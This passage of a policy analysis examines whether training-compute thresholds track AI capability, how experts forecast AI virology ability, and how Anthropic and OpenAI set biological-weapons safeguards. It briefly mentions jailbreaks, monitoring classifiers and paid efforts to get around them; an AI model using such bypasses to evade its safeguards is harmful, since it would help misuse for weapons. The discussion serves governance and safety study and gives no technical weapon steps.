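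Models with a lower loss also tended to do better at practical tasks. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that governments could therefore use a company's chips and electricity to estimate roughly how big an advance was coming, and that they had only a few rich companies to watch. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs need infrastructure that outsiders can detect, and that a government can deny a developer the chips. When the EU drafted its AI law, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI, so counting pre-training compute alone missed little.

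### Algorithmic progress

Suppose that algorithmic progress halves the compute required for a given capability every eight months. Three years contain four and a half halvings, which cut it about 23-fold:

10^26 / 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP

A capability that would have taken 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden signed his executive order, would then take 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP in October 2026.

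Eight months is near the fast end of the recent estimates. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better recipes cut the compute needed for a given score 3.7-fold, and better data cut it 12-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined cut of about 44-fold, which means the compute needed halved about every 13 months.

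| Halving time | Basis | Reduction in three years | New cost of a 10^26 FLOP capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | Patel and Han | 7-fold | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 8 months | Assumption above | 23-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 7.6 months | Threefold yearly fall, cited by MIRI | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

At the slowest rate, a developer who wanted to match the capability of a 10^26 model from 2023 would still cross the EU's threshold today, but at the other two rates the developer would stay well below it.

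Patel and Han's estimate may be too slow because their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10^26. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large models more than small ones, which also makes a single halving time a simplification. Patel and Han suspect their estimate is too fast, because most of their gains came from careful data selection, which may matter less for large models.

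They also tested only public methods. The coding-model company Magic keeps its methods private. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the training compute. The run cost about $500,000. Depending on the text used to compare the two models, the saving in compute ranged from 45-fold for research papers to 127-fold for mathematical reasoning. This is a gap between two developers rather than a rate of progress over time, but it is larger than the gap between the EU's threshold and California's.

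### Reasoning training

Before o1 answers a question, it writes out a long series of steps in which it can break the problem down, find mistakes and try another approach. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning. During training, the model attempts many problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, and the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers become more likely.

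Epoch AI compared o1, at its highest setting, with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it on. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of the MATH mathematics test, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-4o. If OpenAI had spent that compute on more pre-training instead, the scores would hardly have changed. But o1 also uses far more compute than GPT-4o each time it answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

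DeepSeek published more detail than OpenAI, so outsiders can work out the compute behind R1. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning. An experimental version called R1-Zero rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Adding that to the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used in pre-training gives about 4 × 10^24, which matches MIRI's figure for R1.

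Heim and Koessler's advice to exclude refinements after pre-training when counting a model's training compute is now outdated. In 2025, Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. According to Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. Ord estimates that the reinforcement learning used roughly 10^26 FLOP and thinks it improved the model little.

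If Grok 4 is typical, reasoning training first produces gains that take little compute, and later gains take much more. California and the EU count compute from all training, so their thresholds cover the later stage. But a step like the one from GPT-4o to o1, which added a great deal of capability with very little compute, brings a model hardly any closer to those thresholds.

### Inference compute

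Developers and users can also improve a model's answers by using more compute for each one, which doesn't change the model's training compute. The model can reason for longer, or it can produce many answers and a program can pick the best.

An earlier version of Ord's paper, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), offers a rule of thumb for converting inference compute into training compute. It counts both in powers of ten:

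effective training compute = pre-training + 0.7 × extra inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP used 10,000 (10^4) times as much compute on each answer, it would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP (in powers of ten, 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). It would then match a model above both the European and Californian thresholds, even though its own training compute was far below them.

Ord warns that many techniques reach a plateau where extra inference compute brings no gain. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for this plateau in test results from many models and found one in every half-year period. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the models by training compute and averaged the ten best scores at each level of inference. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models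 trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. The models with less training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens, although Ruiloba Portilla states the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.

Counting tokens probably overstates the extra compute the swap requires. A model with fewer parameters does less arithmetic per token, so if the less-trained model is also a third of the size, 14 times as many tokens take only about five times as much compute.

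Extra inference also replaces training compute better on some tasks than on others. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train, and it scored higher at every level of inference. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token. On an easier test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more per token. Extra inference is therefore a poor substitute for training compute when problems are hardest, which is where a new danger is most likely to appear.

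These results make Ord's example of a thousandfold gain look unrealistic for now. A tenfold gain looks quite achievable, and it is enough to make a model just below the European threshold as capable as one just below California's.

Cost is a serious obstacle for a company that wants to serve millions of customers this way, but a much smaller one for somebody who needs a few good answers, such as Ord's example of a person looking for information on how to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Answers are also getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests falls about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold with the data weighted differently and an outlier left out. At either rate, a fourteenfold difference in cost disappears in less than a year.

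Tools add abilities in a similar way. Epoch AI shows that OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scores significantly higher with tools than without them, even though its training compute is the same in both cases.

### Distillation and reuse

A developer can build on an existing model through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". The teacher's outputs carry more information than ordinary text because they include the probability of every possible next token, whereas text shows only the token that came next. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. Meta later distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

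Developers can also train a student model on text that the teacher generates. DeepSeek used R1's answers to fine-tune small open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba. When Microsoft trained its phi-4 model, generating text with GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pre-training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Biden's order did not count the compute used to generate such text toward a model's total. The EU does count it, but like the order, it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

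Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it to train a student model with 5 × 10^24. The company comes under California's law because of the teacher. But a second company could pay for ordinary access to the teacher, train the same student on the teacher's answers and stay below both thresholds. Much of that student's ability would come from a training run forty times the size of its own.

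Distillation can also make the benefits of extra inference permanent. Google DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program used a lot of compute to search through possible moves, then trained itself to predict the results without searching, and repeated the cycle over 29 million games. The best human Go players have ratings in the low 3,000s. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with search and still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional, without it.

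Ord noted in 2025 that no laboratory was known to have made this cycle work for language models, and that it might work only in fields like mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Ruiloba Portilla concluded in August 2026 that the preconditions were in place, because long, high-quality reasoning had become cheap to generate, but that outsiders could not tell whether any company was using the cycle.

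### Hooker's case against fixed numbers

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), published two months before o1 appeared, called compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker, who then led the research lab of the language-model company Cohere, identified inference compute and distillation as ways around the thresholds.

Much of her evidence concerned small models that outperformed large ones. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best score on a public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many. But training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and Falcon 180B took only about five times as much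 compute. Developers now often train small models on far more text than is optimal under the scaling laws, because small models are cheaper to run. The comparison is a strong argument against thresholds based on model size but a weaker one against thresholds based on compute.

Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to answer. A regulator needs to know which abilities a given amount of compute will bring, but scaling laws forecast only the loss. Researchers had a poor record of forecasting particular abilities, and it has not improved much since. When OpenAI published the loss of its models in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

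She also complained that the rules did not explain how to count compute. The method later mattered for DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Its training compute is a third of the European threshold when calculated from those 37 billion, which is the right method because it reflects the arithmetic that the chips performed. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The rules were equally vague about products that combine several models, each of which might fall below the threshold.

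Finally, compute can't distinguish a model that has had safety training from an otherwise identical one that hasn't.

Heim and Koessler can accept most of this, because they would use compute only as a first filter and then use tests to decide what happens next. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, argues that without a filter, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which would ruin many startups and mostly examine models that nobody expects to be dangerous. Alternative filters, such as the number of users, are less closely related to ability, and regulators can often apply them only after release. Ord would also keep the thresholds, despite his warnings about inference. Extra inference helps heavily trained models too, so the most capable models will probably still be among those with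 the most training compute.

This is a good defence of compute as a guide to where a new danger will appear first. It is less convincing about what happens afterwards, which Transformer deliberately leaves aside. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, about the level of today's leading models. If the compute needed for that ability halves every eight months, a developer can reproduce it below California's threshold after about 27 months. If it halves every 13 months, this takes about three and a half years. Distillation or extra inference could shorten either period considerably. A compute threshold therefore gives a few years' warning at best, after which smaller models with the same ability can fall below it.

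### The frontier of 2026

The defenders were right about the most capable models. The leading models of 2026 come from companies with enormous amounts of compute and are well above the California and European thresholds. Magic's efficient recipe doesn't contradict this, because Magic compared its models with open-weight ones.

OpenAI has now published data that help show how its models reached that point. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, gives the loss of OpenAI's base models, which are the models after pre-training and before reasoning training. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

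GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had almost the same loss as GPT-4, from early 2023. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning training and other work after pre-training. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same loss, but overall capability scores of 127 and 149. These comparisons support Hooker, because the models improved greatly while their loss, which is the quantity scaling laws predict, hardly changed.

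Pretraining loss then began to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In early 2025, Caputo and others had reported growing evidence that pretraining was reaching its limits. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the new data refute that view for OpenAI.

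The acceleration alone doesn't restore the link between compute and capability. Under the scaling law above, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by a little less each year. A sevenfold speed-up therefore requires an unusual jump in compute, better methods or data, or both. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks greater efficiency is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, a fixed compute threshold is now going out of date faster than the eight-month calculation implies.

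In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years. In early 2026 it solved its technical problems, applied the accumulated research all at once and used computing power that had been waiting for a large run. The steep line would then show a company catching up, and it should flatten again. The data cover less than a year after the break, which is too short a period to tell which explanation is right. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample of code is small.

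Capability scores don't show the same break in 2026. In a short note on 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that the discrepancy may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). An earlier acceleration in capabilities did not come from improvements in loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

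So even loss, which reflects better methods and data as well as compute, is an unreliable guide to what the finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki, who wants developers to use loss as a shared safety measure. Kaplan explains that loss is excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but leaves out everything the model learns from reinforcement learning. Training compute has the same weakness when a small amount of reinforcement learning adds a lot of ability, and it also misses the improvements in method that loss would reflect.

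## Expert forecasts of when AI would match virologists

If rule-makers can't tell what a finished model can do from its training compute or pretraining loss, they can still ask specialists when to expect a dangerous ability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and skilled forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and how much more likely a human-caused epidemic would then be. Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

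### What the institute asked

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the study. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. The participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME.

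Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The institute then asked for a new estimate for each of thirteen abilities, assuming language models had shown that ability by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if models matched the best team on the Virology Capabilities Test, a troubleshooting exam. Some of the other abilities raised it by about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

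If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but AI companies control only the protection against jailbreaks.

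*We don't know how concerned experts are*, a post on an online forum, objects that only 3% of the 1,500 experts the institute invited completed the survey, which took 5 to 15 hours. People willing to spend that long on the subject may well be more worried than their colleagues, which is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages. It doesn't explain why the forecast date was too late, since worried people would be expected to name an early one.

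### The Virology Capabilities Test

In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, describes how it built the test. Each question presents a laboratory problem and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Sixty-eight virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own experience, and other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them. SecureBio removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, as well as a small amount of material it considered too hazardous. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

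Virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, even though they answered only questions in their own specialities. o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. SecureBio had not expected the experts to do so badly. Its explanation is that each correct answer is one that a few virologists agreed on, and a virologist working alone often misses that consensus. Models are trained on papers, patents and online discussions from the whole field, so they are good at reproducing the consensus.

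The institute had set its bar above the average virologist, at the level of the best of five teams, and o3 reached that too. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, ten months before the survey began, already beat the median virologist. The participants could not have known this, because SecureBio did not publish its results until April 2025. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, later found that the best score on the test's text-only questions had more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025. A forecaster who had seen that trend would probably have chosen an earlier date.

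### Did the experts change their minds?

The experts gave the 1.5% estimate in answer to a hypothetical question, before anyone told them that the hypothetical had come true. But TIME reported in its headline on the study that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same people again to see whether their estimates had risen as they said they would.

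There is an argument that they should have risen. A forecaster's overall estimate is an average over the futures in which models match the team and those in which they don't. If *q* is the probability that models match the team in time to affect the risk in 2028, then

0.3% = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × (risk if they don't)

Even if the risk without such models were zero, *q* could be at most 20%. If *q* is 10%, the risk without them is about 0.17%. (The real figures are medians across many people, so they need not fit the formula exactly.) The experts' low overall estimate therefore depended on the late date they predicted, and once that date proved wrong, their own answers implied a higher estimate.

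However, an expert asked to imagine this result by early 2026 may have assumed that AI would also have advanced astonishingly fast at everything else, including guiding a beginner through an experiment. An expert who learned that o3 had passed the exam without those other advances could reasonably give an estimate well below 1.5%.

The institute has told a different group of forecasters about a real result, from a trial of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted how many novices would complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was 27% for novices with mid-2025 models and 12% for those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, and the difference between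 the two groups of novices was too small to distinguish from chance. The virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 40% and 30%, though there were only 17 of them.

Three months after the original survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half left their estimates unchanged, 26 lowered theirs and nine raised them.

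Experts had thus expected AI to succeed on the written test later than it did, and had overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. The trial's forecasters also gave a median risk estimate of 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. This was less than half the 1.5% that the earlier experts had given for an exam result, although a fivefold improvement in the laboratory is much stronger evidence of danger. The two surveys used different people and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, but the comparison suggests that the earlier experts gave the exam result too much weight.

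AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary that accompanied the test results, takes the opposite view and calls the score a reasonable proxy for useful ability. It argues that the risk has been low because only a few hundred people from top virology programmes had the skills, and none of them wanted to start a pandemic. It also argues that if hundreds of millions of people can get the same skills from a chatbot, the probability of a deliberate release rises by orders of magnitude.

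That multiplication works only if the chatbot passes on the whole skill, and the novices in the trial did not acquire it. The argument is more convincing for people with some training who get stuck on a particular step, since the questions cover those problems. SecureBio cautions that the test does not measure hazard itself, because its techniques are all standard methods with beneficial uses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) pairs the test with a newer one about pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. The newer test is more closely related to the danger, but it is still a test of knowledge.

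### Amodei's two to three years

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had made a bolder forecast to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he said that six months of Anthropic's research with biosecurity experts had found that models could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a biological attack, but "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated from current systems and saw a substantial risk that, in two to three years, models without suitable safeguards would supply "all the missing pieces".

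He based the forecast on the growth of computing. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model grew two- to fivefold a year, chip speed doubled every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency doubled every year. Together, these multiply to growth of roughly 6- to 20-fold a year. No formula converts that growth into skill at biology, so he relied on judgement to get from there to "all the missing pieces".

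Amodei forecast an ability, so the better test is what models could do when his window opened in July 2025, not whether an attack occurred. By then o3 could answer questions about failed experiments better than nearly all virologists, but in a trial, novices with that summer's models did no better than novices with only the internet. The organisers had removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of those models, so safeguards are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The early end of his range was therefore too early for beginners. The trial can't show whether the late end, July 2026, was right, and "substantial risk" is too vague to score precisely. He was right that expert-level advice was close, which most of the institute's participants missed a year and a half later.

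### Forecasts with a score

Other predictions about AI are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Three of the tournament's questions concerned the mathematics test MATH, the multiple-choice exam MMLU and the reading test QuALITY. A fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Domain experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across all four outcomes, domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

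These four misses are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they look, because faster progress in AI would raise all the scores together. But *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* describes two earlier contests, run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks. The 2022 participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

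People who follow AI closely have forecast more accurately over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts for the end of 2025 from a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
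| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Will OpenAI's risk level for biological and similar weapons rise to High? | Medium | 30% chance | Yes | Too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
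| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts create a biological threat. That may be so, but the question depended on OpenAI's own rating, so the forecasters may also have underestimated how cautious the company would be.

Forecasts from expert panels have continued to become outdated quickly. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, the median expert in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* predicted that by the end of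 the year, models would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before that survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

Other forecasters have predicted faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027* described extremely rapid progress from 2025 to 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. By November, as described in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were surprised by how much AI was speeding up its own development and moved their forecasts earlier.

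Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen. Amodei's testimony fits this pattern fairly well.

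### Why the errors arise

Forecasts were inaccurate partly because forecasters were reluctant to extend trends. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that assumed current trends would continue. In the 2025 survey, some people who guessed too low on Cybench had based their forecasts on how hard the tasks seemed instead of how fast scores were rising. Others had expected companies not to publish high hacking scores.

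Passing a benchmark is also easier than doing the work it is meant to represent. A question in the virology test describes the experiment, provides the picture and tells the test-taker that something has gone wrong, whereas a person in a laboratory has to notice the problem and then carry out the solution by hand. Someone asked when AI will match a team of virologists may picture the whole job and give a date much later than when AI matches them on the test.

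SecureBio replies that a beginner can use tutorials and the same chatbots to reach the point where expert advice is needed. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the beginner would use the advice. SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model as good as they were would make them more productive. Almost all said yes, but none of them used language models in their work.

Questions can also be ambiguous. Some people in the 2025 survey may have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year. The survey also asked whether OpenAI's risk level for persuasion would rise, but nobody could score the answers because the company dropped the category. Even when the wording is clear, a score can be misleading if the test is small. One reader of the programming forecast pointed out that its test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved three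 between them, so the apparent five-year error depended on a few problems.

Misjudging when models will reach a test score affects a danger threshold differently from misjudging what the score means. A company that expected models to match the virologists in 2030, and planned its safeguards for then, would have been five years late by its own standard. It would also have been wrong about the models of mid-2025 if it had treated the score as proof that beginners could make a virus. Better forecasts of test scores would fix only the first error. The 2022 tournament suggests that picking out the most accurate forecasters would not fix the second, since accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk people saw.

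## The biological weapons thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised stronger safeguards for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025 they had to decide whether high scores on biology tests meant that their own models could do this. Anthropic applied the safeguards to a model in May, and OpenAI did so in July. Neither company had shown that its model could give novices such help, but neither could rule it out any longer.

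### Novices and experts

Each company has one threshold for models that could help novices make known weapons and a higher one for models that could help experts make new weapons. The table compares the versions in force in mid-2025. Anthropic's wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). OpenAI's wording for the High level comes from its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on that model's tests and safeguards.

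| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, known weapons | CBRN-3: "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them | High: "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm" |
| Experts, new weapons | CBRN-4: "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, for example by designing new weapons | Critical: open a new route to severe harm, which in biology means help with designing new threats |
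| Compared with | Tools available in 2023 | Tools available in 2021 |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Both companies concentrate on biology because an epidemic can spread far beyond its first victims.

Words like "significantly" and "meaningfully" leave much room for judgement. Anthropic's October 2024 definition, quoted in the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, was somewhat more exact. It described attackers with funding and up to a year to work, but no specialised expertise at the start.

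Small gains from one model to the next can go unnoticed in a staged release. Measuring a model's help against a baseline from a fixed year prevents this. But a model can then cross the threshold without adding to the danger, because an attacker in 2026 may be able to get the same help from a rival company's model.

### The studies of January 2024

Two early experiments found little or no uplift. In one, RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others using a language model as well. The two groups' plans did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) quotes the researchers' caution that it would be "prudent to monitor future developments" because AI was changing so quickly.

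OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students and gave half of each group access to GPT-4 in addition to the internet. All 100 participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

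OpenAI had about 25 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the results were a fair reason in early 2024 to think that existing models added little to what a search engine could provide.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, its policy was to "act as though the model has surpassed" that threshold. Anthropic first applied this rule in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4.

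The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

The control group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each group's average by the control group's, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. All the participants, with or without Claude, made critical mistakes.

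Opus 4 therefore scored within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic concluded that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger. The margins of error support that caution, because the trial was too small to distinguish an acceptable model from a dangerous one. Anthropic reports both averages as plus or minus 13 percentage points. If the true averages were 38% without Claude and 50% with Opus 4, the uplift would be only 1.3. If they were 12% and 76%, it would be 6.3.

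No model could have reached the upper limit of 5 in this trial, either. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have meant an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, since the largest possible gain was 75. In practice, the trial could have cleared a model or been inconclusive, but it could not have shown that a model was dangerous.

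Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Limit set in advance | Opus 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% indicates it | 83% | Above the upper limit |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | In between |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Average expert score of 22.1% | Higher, as was the previous model | Saturated |
| Questions about biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 questions | Well below the limit |
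| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Three | Below the limit |

The scores on the long virology tasks are based on five attempts at each. On the questions about weapons, Opus 4 did slightly worse than older Claude models, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model over three days. They found that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

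Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards. It had expected a model to come close to the threshold soon and wanted to practise using them before they were essential. It also reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model did not need them. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called this the first real test of the company's policy.

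The safeguards were fairly narrow. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations in real time, blocked requests and answers that could help with a weapons project from start to finish, but weren't meant to block single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. To prevent theft of the model, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Because the file that holds a model's parameters is so large, these limits would make it slow to copy and give the company a chance to notice the theft.

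Anthropic's decision to introduce the ASL-3 safeguards was sensible despite the weak evidence, because even a small danger can justify a safeguard that imposes little burden. Anthropic later reported that the burden on its operations had been reasonable.

Soon afterwards, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such tests reveal much about an amateur's chances of making a weapon. Anthropic itself called written planning trials much weaker evidence than real-world scenarios, where an attacker also needs materials, persistence and tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to put into words).

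### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

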